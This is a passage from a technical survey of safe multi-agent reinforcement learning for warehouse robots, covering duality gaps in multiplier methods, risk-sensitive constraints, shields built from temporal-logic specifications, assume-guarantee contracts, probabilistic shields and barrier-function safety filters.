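In the last row, the gap is only a third of a percent of the reward, yet one of the two policies the algorithm may return incurs the cost every time. With a constant step size, the multiplier rises 99 times faster than it falls, so about one training round in a hundred ends with that policy. An engineer who trusts the multiplier to have enforced the limit might miss this problem, though measuring the final policy's cost before deployment would reveal it immediately.

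### How far multiplier methods can miss

Chen and colleagues give a second example, a game that continues forever with a discount factor of 1/2. Two agents choose 0 or 1 at every step and share a reward of 1 whenever they match. There are two safety scores, one for matching on 0 and one for matching on 1, and each must total at least 1/8. If the agents use the same probabilities at every step and randomise independently, their best return is 1.25, which they get by both choosing the same action a quarter of the time. The dual value is 2, so the gap is 3/4.

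The multiplier method never finds a feasible policy here, however long training runs. It alternates between "both always choose 0" and "both always choose 1", each of which scores 0 on one of the two requirements.

For the general case, Chen and colleagues state a bound on the expected shortfall of a policy drawn at random from the $T$ training rounds. Let $\Delta$ be the duality gap, $x_k$ the expected shortfall on requirement $k$, and $\Lambda_k$ a cap on its multiplier. The bound has the form

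$$\sum_k \Lambda_k\, x_k \;\le\; \frac{\text{constant}}{\sqrt{T}} + 2\Delta.$$

More training shrinks the first term on the right but not the second, so a positive gap can leave a violation that no amount of training removes.

The example above contradicts even this bound when it is applied to individual policies. With the most favourable constants, the theorem's formula gives caps of about 14.7. Every policy falls short by 1/8 on one requirement, so the left side of the bound stays at about 1.8, while the right side falls towards 1.5. The error is in the last part of the proof, which requires one comparison multiplier for all rounds but uses a different one for each. With a fixed multiplier, the proof covers the average scores across rounds, not the shortfall of each round's policy.

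If the two agents use the same random number to pick a training round, and both use the policy from that round, they get a return of 2 and score about 1 on each requirement. If each agent picks a round independently, they match only half the time and their return falls to 1. At the warehouse crossing, picking independently could cause crashes even if every saved joint policy is safe, because some policies may let robot 1 go and others robot 2.

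Agents can follow a timetable instead of using the random number. In the matching game with a discount factor of 1/2, the fourth step counts for exactly 1/8. If both agents choose 1 at that step and 0 at every other step, both requirements hold and the return is 2. This removes the gap of 3/4 without randomising, so the gap depends on the rule that each agent must keep the same policy at every step. A timetable cannot help in the two-by-two game if the agents play it only once.

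### Papers that claim a zero gap

Khan and Subramanian (2023) reach the opposite conclusion in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*. They prove that the duality gap is zero for a cooperative team in which each agent acts on its own observations, given countably many observations, finitely many actions and bounded constraint costs. They explicitly assume that each agent randomises independently of the others, so shared randomness does not explain the difference.

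The theorem conflicts with the two-by-two game. If the agents play that game at the first step and every later reward and cost is zero, all the stated assumptions hold, including Slater's condition. But the best feasible reward is still 3.09 and the dual value is still 3.5.

The proof requires a convex set, but the set it uses is not convex. Each agent picks one of its policies at random before the start, and the set consists of all such independent choices. It includes "both agents always play 1" and "both always play 2", which are trivially independent, but an equal mix of these is the shared coin, which is not independent. If the agents could share one random draw before the start, the set would be convex and the conclusion would hold.

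*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023), a longer paper, includes the same step and builds a learning method on the theorem. Khan and Subramanian warn that a policy that is best at the right multiplier may still break the limits, which applies even where the gap really is zero. They consider this fairly harmless during learning, because the multipliers keep responding to violations. That is reasonable for an average over training, but those responses give no protection once someone freezes and deploys a policy.

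Readers of a strong duality claim for several agents should therefore check whether the agents may coordinate their random choices, through a common signal, a timetable or a central controller. They should also check what the algorithm outputs, since a guarantee for the average of many policies doesn't cover the last one. A warehouse can often supply the common signal easily, for example by broadcasting a random number each morning, provided that every robot receives it.

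### Limits that hold only on average

Even with a zero gap, a cost limit would bound only the average cost over runs. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual penalty term in a multiplier method enforces only this weak form of safety. They change the term so that the same kind of algorithm can limit either the probability of a violation or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst cases.

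The idea is easiest to see for the total cost $C$ of a run. To keep the probability of more than $b$ collisions below $\delta$, the engineer replaces the number of collisions with a cost of 1 that falls due once, when the total first passes $b$. The expected value of this cost is the probability in question:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{C > b\}\right] = \Pr[C > b] \le \delta.$$

The agents' state must now include the running total, because the same collision is free early on and costly later.

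CVaR depends on how bad the bad runs are, not only on how common they are. For the worst share $\kappa$ of runs, it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\kappa(C) = \min_u \left\{ u + \frac{1}{\kappa}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(C - u,\, 0)\right] \right\}.$$

For a fixed threshold $u$, this again contains an ordinary expectation, so a multiplier method can handle it. In the earlier example, one of ten equally likely runs had three collisions and the rest had none, so the system met a limit of 0.5 on expected cost. The worst fifth of runs is the run with three collisions and one with none, so the CVaR is 1.5 and the policy violates a limit of 0.5 on CVaR.

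Both variants strengthen the specification, but neither fixes the method's problems. In the two-by-two game, the cost is either 0 or 1, so the limit on expected cost is already a limit on the probability of the costly action, and the duality gap is the same for both. When $\delta$ is small, a chance limit also concerns rare events, and estimating their probability from trial runs is as slow as estimating the effect of a large accident penalty.

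### Taking turns to improve

One way to avoid the gap is to drop the team-wide multiplier. Alatur and colleagues propose coordinate ascent, in which only one agent changes its policy at a time. The team starts from a feasible joint policy. In each round, every agent works out how much it could gain by changing its own policy within the limits while the others keep theirs. The agent with the largest gain then changes its policy. The procedure stops when no agent can gain more than a small amount.

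With the other agents fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, for which the duality gap is zero. Each policy change raises $\Phi$, which is bounded. For $n$ agents, runs of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, Alatur and colleagues prove that $2nH/\epsilon$ rounds are enough to reach an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium. Every joint policy along the way meets the limits, as long as the single-agent solver returns only feasible policies. If the solver exceeds the limits even slightly, the team can get stuck at an infeasible policy.

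The equilibrium is not necessarily a good one. In the two-by-two game, if both agents start by always choosing action 1, neither can gain by changing its policy alone, so the procedure stops immediately with a reward of 3. To reach 3.09, it would have to start with one agent choosing action 2 about 71% of the time. The loss is small here, but the theorem does not bound it in general.

The team also needs a feasible policy to start from. If there is only one limit, the engineer can find one by training the agents only to minimise the limited cost, which requires no randomisation and therefore no coordination. With several limits, finding a feasible policy can be computationally hard.

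Alatur and colleagues tested coordinate ascent on two robots in a 4 × 4 grid. Both robots start in one corner and head for a target cell, and they collide if they share any other cell. The limit was 0.1 expected collisions in a run of six steps. Over 20 repetitions, the robots started with no collisions and converged to a rate close to the limit, colliding once in about 10% of runs. Under a policy that solves the multiplier problem for the same grid, they collide once in every run, ten times the limit. Coordinate ascent met the constraint, but the robots collided about as often as it allowed because the objective doesn't reward them for staying below the limit.

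These results assume that the agents know how the environment works. If they have to learn it, the number of samples they need grows steeply. When they must also stay within the limit while exploring, the bound on that number grows with $H^{10}/\epsilon^5$, where $H$ is the length of a run, so doubling $H$ multiplies the bound by about a thousand. The learning theorems also require that each agent can bring the team strictly below the limit on its own, whatever the others do. Two robots at a crossing satisfy this, because either can yield. Three robots with a shared collision limit generally don't, because the third can't stop the other two from hitting each other.

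### Fixing the broken limit first

Chen and colleagues propose another method without multipliers. In each round, it checks whether the team misses any safety requirement by more than a set tolerance. If so, all agents adjust their policies to better meet that requirement and ignore the reward. Otherwise, they adjust their policies to improve the reward. All agents update at the same time, and each uses only an estimate of how its own action affects the team's score.

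A different error replaces the duality gap in the analysis. It measures how far the effect of a joint action differs from the sum of the individual effects. The error is zero when each agent contributes separately, for example when every robot's energy use adds to a total. It remains for collisions, because the harm comes from the combination of actions.

This method works in the matching game with a gap of 3/4, where multipliers fail. The agents' probabilities settle near the true optimum from suitable starting points, and the policy was feasible after about 2,500 rounds in simulation.

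Chen and colleagues also construct a game with the opposite result. The agents earn a reward only if both choose 0, and a safety score whenever they match. The safety score must be at least 1.8 out of a possible 2. The multiplier method finds the optimum, both always choosing 0, in a single round. If the agents' initial probabilities of choosing 0 add up to 1, the other method never meets the safety requirement, and its score stays at or below 1. This includes the most common starting point, where each agent picks both actions equally often. Neither agent changes its policy from there because neither can improve the match rate alone.

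### Letting the multiplier run after training

When a multiplier method meets the limit only on average over rounds, the agents can keep cycling after training. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) does this by adding the multipliers to the state. The agent learns a policy $\pi(a \mid s, \lambda)$ for a range of multiplier values, and during deployment the multipliers continue to rise and fall with the actual costs.

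With several agents, the multiplier $\lambda$ can also serve as the shared signal that independent randomisation lacks. Suppose the agents play the two-by-two game repeatedly. While $\lambda$ is below 1, both choose 2 and $\lambda$ rises. Once it passes 1, both choose 1 and it falls. They make each choice half the time, so they earn 3.5 on average and meet the limit of 1/2 on average, without flipping a coin.

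*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents with separate rewards. The agents solve the penalised game with the current multipliers, run the solution for a fixed period, and update the multipliers from the costs they incur. The main theorem is that the resulting sequence of policies, taken as a whole, forms a time-varying equilibrium of the constrained game, though no single policy in it has to satisfy the cost limits.

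Such a guarantee suits wear, energy use or radiation dose, where only the long-run total matters. It is less suitable for collisions, because it allows a robot to operate unsafely for a while and make up for it later. All agents must also hold the same multiplier. If one robot at the crossing misses an update, it may still be taking its turn to go first when the other robot has already started its own turn.

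### Small steps within the limits

The methods so far solve a complete learning problem in every round, which takes a lot of computation with neural networks. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduces MACPO, which instead limits each policy update to a small change. The agents update one after another, and each accounts for the changes that earlier agents have made. An agent may change its policy only in ways that it estimates will raise the team's return and keep its own costs within their limits.

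Gu and colleagues prove that, in the idealised version of their algorithm, the return never falls from one update to the next and every policy produced during training meets the limits. This guarantee is stronger than that of a multiplier method because it covers training as well as the final policy. It doesn't imply that the team finds the best feasible policy. The practical version replaces exact quantities with sample estimates and simplified formulas, so the proof no longer applies to it directly.

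RMACPO, a variant of MACPO, broke the limit of one collision per robot per run at every team size in the robot tests by Du and colleagues, described with the penalty results. Even if the reported collision cost is the total for all the robots, it was two and a half to four times the limit. The networks, the estimates or the amount of training may each have caused this, and the comparison does not separate their effects. The limit was also generous, since a team of nine robots could have had nine collisions in every run and still met it.

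## Blocking unsafe actions while agents learn and act

A shield prevents agents from taking unsafe actions, whereas penalties and cost limits leave those actions available and only discourage them. It either offers the agents only safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice before it takes effect. The nuclear-plant robots worked under a similar restriction, but theirs came from one verified plan, while a shield lets agents learn which safe actions to choose.

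### How to build a shield

The designer needs a safety formula and a model of the environment. The first step is to convert the formula into an automaton, as Almanac does. For example, the earlier crossing rule $\neg \mathit{enter}\; \mathsf{W}\; \mathit{clear}$ needs three states: "waiting", "cleared" and, if the robot enters too early, "failed".

The second step is to combine the automaton with the model. Each combined state $x$ records the states of both the environment and the automaton. A rule about the order of events then becomes a rule about which combined states to avoid.

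The third step is to find the states from which the agents can stay safe forever. The algorithm starts with all states in which the automaton has not failed, and repeatedly discards those that offer no safe way on:

$$W_0 = \{x : x \text{ has not failed}\}, \qquad W_{k+1} = \{x \in W_k : \mathrm{Post}(x,a) \subseteq W_k \text{ for some joint action } a\}.$$

$\mathrm{Post}(x,a)$ is the set of states that could follow $x$ after joint action $a$. A finite model has finitely many states to discard, so the procedure stops at some set $W$, called the winning region.

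Suppose a robot drives towards a crossing that another robot is blocking. At each step it can raise its speed by one, lower it by one, or keep it the same, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. If it is one cell away at speed 2, it hits the other robot even if it brakes, so the first round discards this state. If it is three cells away at speed 3, braking avoids a crash at this step but leaves it one cell away at speed 2, so the second round discards this state too. From four cells away at speed 3, the robot can still stop in time.

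Finally, the shield allows a joint action $a$ in state $x$ only if $\mathrm{Post}(x,a) \subseteq W$, so every allowed action keeps the system in $W$. Every state in $W$ has at least one allowed action, so a system that starts in $W$ never leaves it and never violates the formula. This guarantee does not depend on the agents' rewards or policies, so it holds whether they explore at random, are fully trained or keep changing.

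The guarantee assumes that the system starts in $W$, that the shield knows the current state, and that the model contains every transition that can really happen. The model doesn't need their probabilities. Later sections cover model errors and shields based on a backup controller, for robots with too many states to list.

### One shield for the team or one for each region

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe their work as the first to give multi-agent reinforcement learning safety guarantees expressed in linear temporal logic (LTL). Their centralised shield checks the agents' joint action at every step. If the action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' choices as possible. It also penalises each agent whose choice it changed, so that the agent learns to avoid such choices.

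The shield's model can be much coarser than the environment. For two robots in a corridor of six cells, the model records only the distance between them and how their moves change that distance. If the robots are side by side and one tries to move into the other's cell, the shield makes that robot stay in place. The robots still have to learn everything else about their surroundings.

The effort of building a centralised shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build one for more than two agents on their grid maps, so they also propose factored shielding, in which several shields each monitor one region, such as a block of 3 × 3 cells. To cross a border, an agent requests to leave one shield and join the next. If the next shield rejects the request, the agent stays where it is, and its current shield must account for this in advance.

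This division by region suits collisions because each one happens in one place. A rule that at most two robots may charge at once, wherever the chargers are, would be harder to divide this way. The robots also still need to communicate, because each shield checks several agents' choices before they take effect, and neighbouring shields must agree on every border crossing.

In the main experiments, two agents had to reach their targets on each of four maps. They learned with CQ-learning, a form of Q-learning in which an agent takes the other into account only where they conflict. The table shows averages over ten training runs, each evaluated after 1,000 episodes with 5% random actions.

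| Map | Collisions without shield | Reward without shield | Reward with centralised shield | Reward with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

No agents collided under either type of shield. The centralised shield also raised the reward on three maps, perhaps because it removed unsafe actions that disrupt learning. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe the policies learned under factored shields as similar in quality, but on the MIT map these policies earned only about half as much reward. The agents there took fewer than two extra steps, each with a penalty of 1, so most of the difference must have another cause, such as penalties for hitting walls.

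Larger penalties did not work as well as a shield. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues raised the collision penalty for independent Q-learners, the agents still collided sometimes and took longer to reach their targets. On two maps, they learned to stop pursuing their targets.

Factored shields also worked with neural networks. Four simulated agents trained for 20,000 episodes in each of two navigation tasks. Shielded agents never collided, while unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. In the task with more collisions, the unshielded agents earned higher rewards. The experiments restricted positions to steps of 0.1, so the guarantee covers this simplified version and not the original continuous environment.

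### What separate rules lose

Robots that can't communicate while they work need separate shields. Each shield gives one robot a set of allowed actions, called a mask. Adalat and colleagues show a possible drawback of this with an example that matches the warehouse crossing. Each robot chooses 1 (go) or 0 (yield), and only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. Suppose robot 1 has an urgent parcel, so the team gets the highest reward from (1,0).

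A centralised shield allows the other three joint actions, including the best one. If each robot may instead take only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, both masks contain only 0, because going is unsafe if the other robot also goes. The robots then never crash, but neither ever crosses.

Separate masks need not be this strict. If robot 1 chooses from a set $R_1$ and robot 2 from a set $R_2$, they can produce any combination in $R_1 \times R_2$, so all of those combinations must be safe. At the crossing, the two largest possibilities are

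$$\{0,1\} \times \{0\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \{0\} \times \{0,1\}.$$

The masks $\{0,1\} \times \{0\}$ let robot 1 go and require robot 2 to yield, which keeps the best joint action available, while $\{0\} \times \{0,1\}$ rules it out. No pair of masks allows all three safe joint actions while blocking the unsafe one, so the designer must choose in advance which robot may go.

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) derives a separate mask for each agent from a centralised shield. As Adalat and colleagues describe it, the method starts from a joint action known to be safe and then adds actions to each agent's mask. It accepts an addition only if every combination of allowed actions stays safe and each agent can still work out the state of its shield from its own information. At the crossing, the method could start from (0,0)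 and add "go" for robot 1, but it would then have to reject "go" for robot 2. The method doesn't consider reward when choosing which robot to try first, so it could try robot 2 first and lose the best joint action.

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024), agents have a fixed order, and each may rely only on promises by agents earlier in it. For example, if robot 2 comes first and promises to yield, robot 1 can rely on this and go. The agents also train in an order that follows these dependencies, so each one learns alongside partners whose behavior will not change later.

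This kind of order works for a line of vehicles in which each relies on the one ahead, but not for robots driving round a loop. Every robot in a loop has another ahead of it, so if each can keep its distance only when the robot ahead does, none can come first in the order.

### Contracts certified as a whole

Adalat and colleagues remove the need for an order by checking all the promises together. Their contract contains one promise for each agent, written as an LTL safety formula. The promises must together imply the shared specification, and the agents must be able to keep all of them from the start.

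For the second test, the algorithm combines the model with one automaton for each promise. It then discards states as before, but with a stricter condition for keeping them:

$$W_{k+1} = \left\{x \in W_k : \begin{array}{l}\text{there are non-empty masks } R_1, \dots, R_n \text{ such that} \\ \mathrm{Post}(x,a) \subseteq W_k \text{ for every } a \in R_1 \times \cdots \times R_n\end{array}\right\}.$$

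$W_0$ contains the states in which no promise has failed. If the initial state is among the remaining states, the algorithm certifies the contract and gives each agent its mask for each of those states. When several combinations of masks work, it picks the one with the most actions in total.

The proof of the soundness theorem proceeds one step at a time, so it avoids circular reasoning even though the robots' promises rely on one another. All promises hold at the start. If they have held so far and the system is in the winning region, any combination of allowed actions leads to another state in the region, where they still hold. No promise is ever broken, so the shared specification holds on every run.

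The agents don't need to communicate during a run, but each must be able to work out its own mask from the contract and what it has observed. Adalat and colleagues state this as a separate condition, which a designer has to check. A robot that can't detect whether the crossing is occupied may be unable to determine which mask applies.

Because a mask may contain a single action, a state survives whenever one safe joint action exists. The mask condition therefore removes no more states than a central controller enforcing the same promises would. An extra promise mainly determines which masks the agents receive. At the crossing, two pairs of masks tie for largest, and the promise "robot 2 always yields" selects the pair that keeps the best joint action.

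### Choosing among certified contracts

Before training, the algorithm goes through candidate contracts made of short formulas and keeps those that pass both tests. A safe contract can still be a poor one for the task, so the agents try different contracts during training. They use one contract for a block of episodes, record the team's average return, and then choose the contract $\mathcal{C}$ with the highest value of

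$$\hat{\mu}_{\mathcal{C}} + b\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+N)}{N_{\mathcal{C}}}}.$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the average return under contract $\mathcal{C}$, $N_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the number of blocks spent on it, and $N$ is the total number of blocks for all contracts (at least 1). Older blocks count for gradually less in all three, because returns under a contract change as the agents learn. The second term favours contracts that the agents have not tried recently, and $b$ sets how strongly.

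Trying contracts in this way doesn't endanger the agents, because every option is already certified. Adalat and colleagues prove that safety holds through any sequence of contracts, as long as all agents switch together between episodes. Masks from different contracts can be unsafe when combined, as can saved policies from different training rounds.

The safety proof doesn't cover performance. Adalat and colleagues show that the best policy under the certified contracts is the best safe policy overall if at least one contract allows that policy. They do not prove that the selection method finds this contract. If the agents observe the full state, searching only deterministic policies doesn't reduce the best achievable performance here, whereas it can under a cost limit.

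The experiments used six environments with two or three learning agents each. The table shows how many candidate contracts the search considered and how many it certified. The last column shows how many of the certified contracts the search retained were stricter than the shared specification.

| Environment | Safety requirement | Considered | Certified | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Following cars keep a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
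| Connector | Reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Flatland | No train gets deadlocked | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No attempt to load food fails | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner always has a way back | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RWARE | Idle robots don't block urgent loads | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

The search in Car Platoon covered the most candidates but certified fewer than 0.2% of them. In Pressure Plate only one contract passed, so the agents had no choice. The last column suggests that the choice was narrow elsewhere too. Adalat and colleagues describe the foraging library as small, despite its 390 certified contracts.

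Adalat and colleagues report that no ordinary separate shield exists for Connector, Pressure Plate or RWARE. In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a runner crosses to a goal, and the runner must always be able to get back. If the holders might leave at any moment, no mask lets the runner through safely. The certified contract commits each holder to staying on its plate until the runner reaches the goal. Without a contract, the shielded agents had to use a rule that kept the runner out of the doorways and everything beyond them, so they had little chance of doing well.

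"Ordinary" here means that each mask must be safe whatever the other agents do, which is the strict rule that stops both robots at the crossing. The 2022 method of adding actions to a safe joint action should still give every agent at least one action wherever a centralised shield does, if the agents can identify the shield's state. The experiments don't include that method. In RWARE, a simulated warehouse, no certified contract was stricter than the shared specification, so fixing the robots' masks together was enough without any further promise.

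The Pressure Plate contract doesn't seem to need circular promises either. A holder can stay on its plate whatever the others do, so the holders could promise first and the runner could rely on them. The same is true of the crossing. Adalat and colleagues proved that circular promises are sound, but these two examples don't show that agents benefit from them.

Where ordinary separate shields did exist, contracts led to higher rewards, approaching those of a centrally controlled and shielded team. Adalat and colleagues present the rewards as curves from three training runs per setting and base their case for safety on the theorems. Training took about as long with contracts as with ordinary shields, typically under an hour, but this excludes the time needed to build the library. The environments were also small, such as the Flatland test with two trains on a 7 × 3 grid. Each extra agent enlarges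 the model and adds another automaton, so these results don't show that the method would work for a large warehouse.

### Allowing a small risk

An ordinary shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. If every route has some risk, the winning region is empty and the shield has no actions to allow. Probabilistic shields permit violations up to a stated probability, but the recent results below apply only to single agents.

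*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fully known model and drops only the requirement of absolute safety. In one of its examples, adapted here to the warehouse, a robot passes two junctions and then a ramp. At each junction, it can take a shortcut with a 10% risk of an accident or a detour with no risk. The ramp has an unavoidable 10% risk.

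A common type of probabilistic shield compares each action with the safest one available. Suppose it allows any action that at most doubles the lowest achievable risk. If the robot takes only detours, its total risk is 10%. One shortcut raises the total to $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$, so the shield allows it. The comparison is the same at the second junction, so the shield allows that shortcut too, which raises the total to $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$, nearly three times the minimum. To keep the total below 20%, the shield would have to track whether the robot had already taken a shortcut.

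When a formula must hold on every run, a shield can be safe and never interfere with a policy that is already safe. But Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can do both, even with memory.

Suppose a robot goes left or right at random, with equal probability. On either side it can act safely or take an action that always causes an accident, and the risk limit is 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous action on only one side meets the limit, whichever side that is. A shield that never interferes with safe policies must therefore allow the dangerous action on both sides, so it also allows a policy that takes it on both and always ends in an accident. The robot goes only one way in any single run, so the shield can't check what the policy would have done on the other side.

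This resembles the crossing, where either robot may go but not both. Heck and colleagues describe several ways to choose. A pessimistic shield assumes the policy acts as unsafely as possible on the branches the robot did not take. This keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it was no more permissive than an ordinary shield. An optimistic shield assumes the policy acts as safely as possible on those branches, so it never blocks a safe policy but allows some unsafe ones.

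They also construct shields that gradually allow more decisions while staying within the limit. They go through recorded decisions and add each one to the shield only if the worst policy it would then allow still meets the limit. The order matters because adding a decision of little value early can use up risk that a later one needs. Such a shield may also need a large record before it allows much. It can change between runs but not during one, because changing it mid-run could let an unsafe policy through.

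In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) also drop the assumption that the transition probabilities are known. They use data from earlier runs or a simulator to estimate a range for each probability, and they design the shield for the worst values in those ranges. The guarantee then combines a confidence level with a bound on the probability of a violation. For example, the designer may be 95% confident that this probability is at most 1%.

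Their shield gives the agent a risk budget, which the agent divides among the possible next states. In the left-right example, an agent with a budget of 0.5 can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, because the average is 0.5, but it can't assign 1 to both. If the agent can tell from its data only that the probability of going left is between 0.4 and 0.6, the average of the first division could be as high as 0.6, so the shield rejects it. The agent can then assign at most 5/6 to the left, so it may take the dangerous action there with a probability of at most 5/6. More data would narrow the range and let the agent use more of its budget.

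Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for all probabilities in the ranges. This is compatible with the impossibility result because the shields that Heck and colleagues study receive only the agent's past and present choices, while this one also requires the agent to commit in advance to how it will divide the risk.

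In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) present a shielding method that needs no data beforehand. They assume only that the designer knows which transitions are possible, and they estimate the probabilities while the agent learns. They recompute the shield as the estimates improve.

This creates a conflict between safety and exploration. Suppose an action's estimated risk lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, but then the agent can't collect the data that might show the risk is under the limit. An optimistic shield allows the action, even though its true risk may exceed the limit.

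The shield also ignores risk from earlier in the run. It checks only whether the agent can keep the risk over a set number of future steps below the limit. In the ramp example, even if all the probabilities were known, a 20% limit would allow both shortcuts, which together carry a 27.1% risk. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows those closest to the safest one. An engineer who needs a bound on the risk of a whole run would therefore have to establish it separately.

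A small, centrally controlled team could use these methods by treating each joint action as one action. Robots that act separately would also have to agree on how to divide the risk budget, because their combined risk can exceed it if two robots each use the full amount. Adalat and colleagues leave probabilistic guarantees to future work.

### Learning the shield itself

*Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) relaxes the most assumptions, but its method is for teams. The environment only has to report when a joint action causes a violation, so the designer doesn't need to provide a model or a safety formula.

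For each agent $i$, a neural network learns a score $F_i(s,a_i)$ between 0 and 1 for every action, and the agent may take actions with a score above 0.5. The method rescales the scores so that each agent's best action always gets 1, which means that no mask is ever empty. To train the networks, it combines the scores into a prediction for the joint action:

$$F(s,a) = \max\left\{D(s,a),\; \min_i F_i(s,a_i)\right\}.$$

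The target for $F$ is 1 if the joint action was safe and close to 0 if it caused a violation. If $F$ is close to 0 for an unsafe joint action, the lowest individual score must also be close to 0, so at least one agent's mask excludes its part of that action. The additional network $D$ accounts for safe joint actions that the masks can't allow. At the crossing, for example, the masks might let robot 1 go and require robot 2 to yield. $D$ then gives a high score to "robot 1 yields, robot 2 goes", which is safe but excluded by the masks. Learned masks therefore have the same limits on coordination as calculated ones.

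Melcer and colleagues tested the method on a navigation grid and in two kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, with ten training runs for each. In all three settings, the average number of unsafe actions per episode fell to zero. On the grid, agents without a shield first learned to collide on purpose, because a collision ended the episode and let them avoid the penalty for further steps. The learned shield soon blocked this. In the kitchens, shielded agents received nearly as much reward as unshielded ones, while agents with a large collision penalty learned nothing useful.

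These results do not guarantee safety. The shield learns from violations, so it can't prevent the first ones, and the network may misjudge a state it did not encounter in training. The method suits robots that can learn in a simulator or survive some collisions.

Melcer and colleagues also assume that every state has a safe joint action, but this assumption fails for vehicles that need time to brake. In the earlier braking example, the robot three cells away at speed 3 has not yet violated the safety requirement, so the learned shield may treat its actions as safe until a crash is unavoidable. Melcer and colleagues suggest also labelling actions as unsafe if they lead to states from which the agents cannot continue safely, but they have not tested this. The method also requires every agent to observe the whole state. Without full observation, no algorithm can decide in general whether suitable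 separate controllers exist, even when the designer has a model.

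## Safe distances and backup controllers for moving robots

The positions and speeds of real robots vary continuously, so no algorithm can check their states one by one to compute a shield. Robots can also collide between two time steps of a model. Engineers therefore look for a formula that covers infinitely many states at once, or they check while the robots are moving that they could still stop.

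### Barrier functions

A barrier function $h(x)$ assigns a number to every state $x$. The number is zero or positive in a region without collisions and negative outside it. Robots that start in this region stay there if their joint action $a$ always satisfies

$$\dot h(x,a) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha > 0$ is a constant that the designer chooses. The condition lets $h$ fall, but more slowly the closer it is to zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. After time $t$, $h$ is at least $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which is never negative if $h(0)$ isn't.

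A function $h$ counts as a barrier function only if, in every state, the robots have at least one action that satisfies the condition and is within the limits of their motors and brakes. The safety theorem that Garg and colleagues present also assumes that the model of the robots' motion is exact, that nothing disturbs the robots, and that their actions change continuously with the state.

A learned policy doesn't need to know about $h$. A safety filter takes the joint action that the policy proposes and applies the closest one that satisfies the condition:

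$$\min_a \; \lVert a - a_{\text{learned}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,a) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

In many robot models the condition is linear in $a$, so a computer can solve this problem many times a second. The filter exists before training starts, so it can protect the robots while they learn and afterwards.

### Two robots on a collision course

Suppose two warehouse robots drive towards each other along an aisle at 1 m/s each. Each can brake at up to $b = 1$ m/s², and their centres must stay at least 0.6 m apart. Let the spare distance $g$ be the distance between their centres minus 0.6 m, and let $v$ be the closing speed, here 2 m/s.

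The spare distance alone is not a barrier function. If it reaches zero while the robots are still closing at 2 m/s, no amount of braking can keep it from becoming negative. Together, the robots can reduce the closing speed by $2b$ per second, so they need $v^2/(4b) = 1$ m of spare distance to stop. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, test a function from earlier work that takes this into account. On a line it becomes

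$$h = \sqrt{4bg} - v.$$

The square root is the highest closing speed from which the robots can still stop. If $q$ is their combined braking, the barrier condition works out as

$$q \ge v\sqrt{b/g} - \alpha h.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and both robots still at full speed, it requires the following:

| Spare distance | $h$ | Combined braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2 | None |
| 2.25 m | 1 | 0.33 m/s² |
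| 1 m | 0 | 2 m/s² (both brake fully) |

At 1 m, the condition requires the robots to brake as hard as they can, and they stop with their centres 0.6 m apart. The required braking never exceeds $2b$ in the safe region, so $h$ works for two robots on a line.

The constant $\alpha$ determines how early the robots react. At full speed, they start to brake with 13.7 m to spare if $\alpha = 0.1$, 2.6 m if $\alpha = 1$, and 1.2 m if $\alpha = 10$. Zhang and colleagues saw the effect of $\alpha$ in simulations with simpler hand-made functions that ignore the braking limit. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the robots were fairly safe, but many never reached their goals. At $\alpha = 1$, they collided more often because the filter required more than their motors could deliver.

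The proof also assumes that the robots adjust their actions continuously. The simulated controllers act every 0.03 seconds, and in that time the two warehouse robots move 6 cm closer together. A designer therefore has to add a margin for the time between updates and for any delay in the sensors and brakes.

### Dividing the work of avoidance

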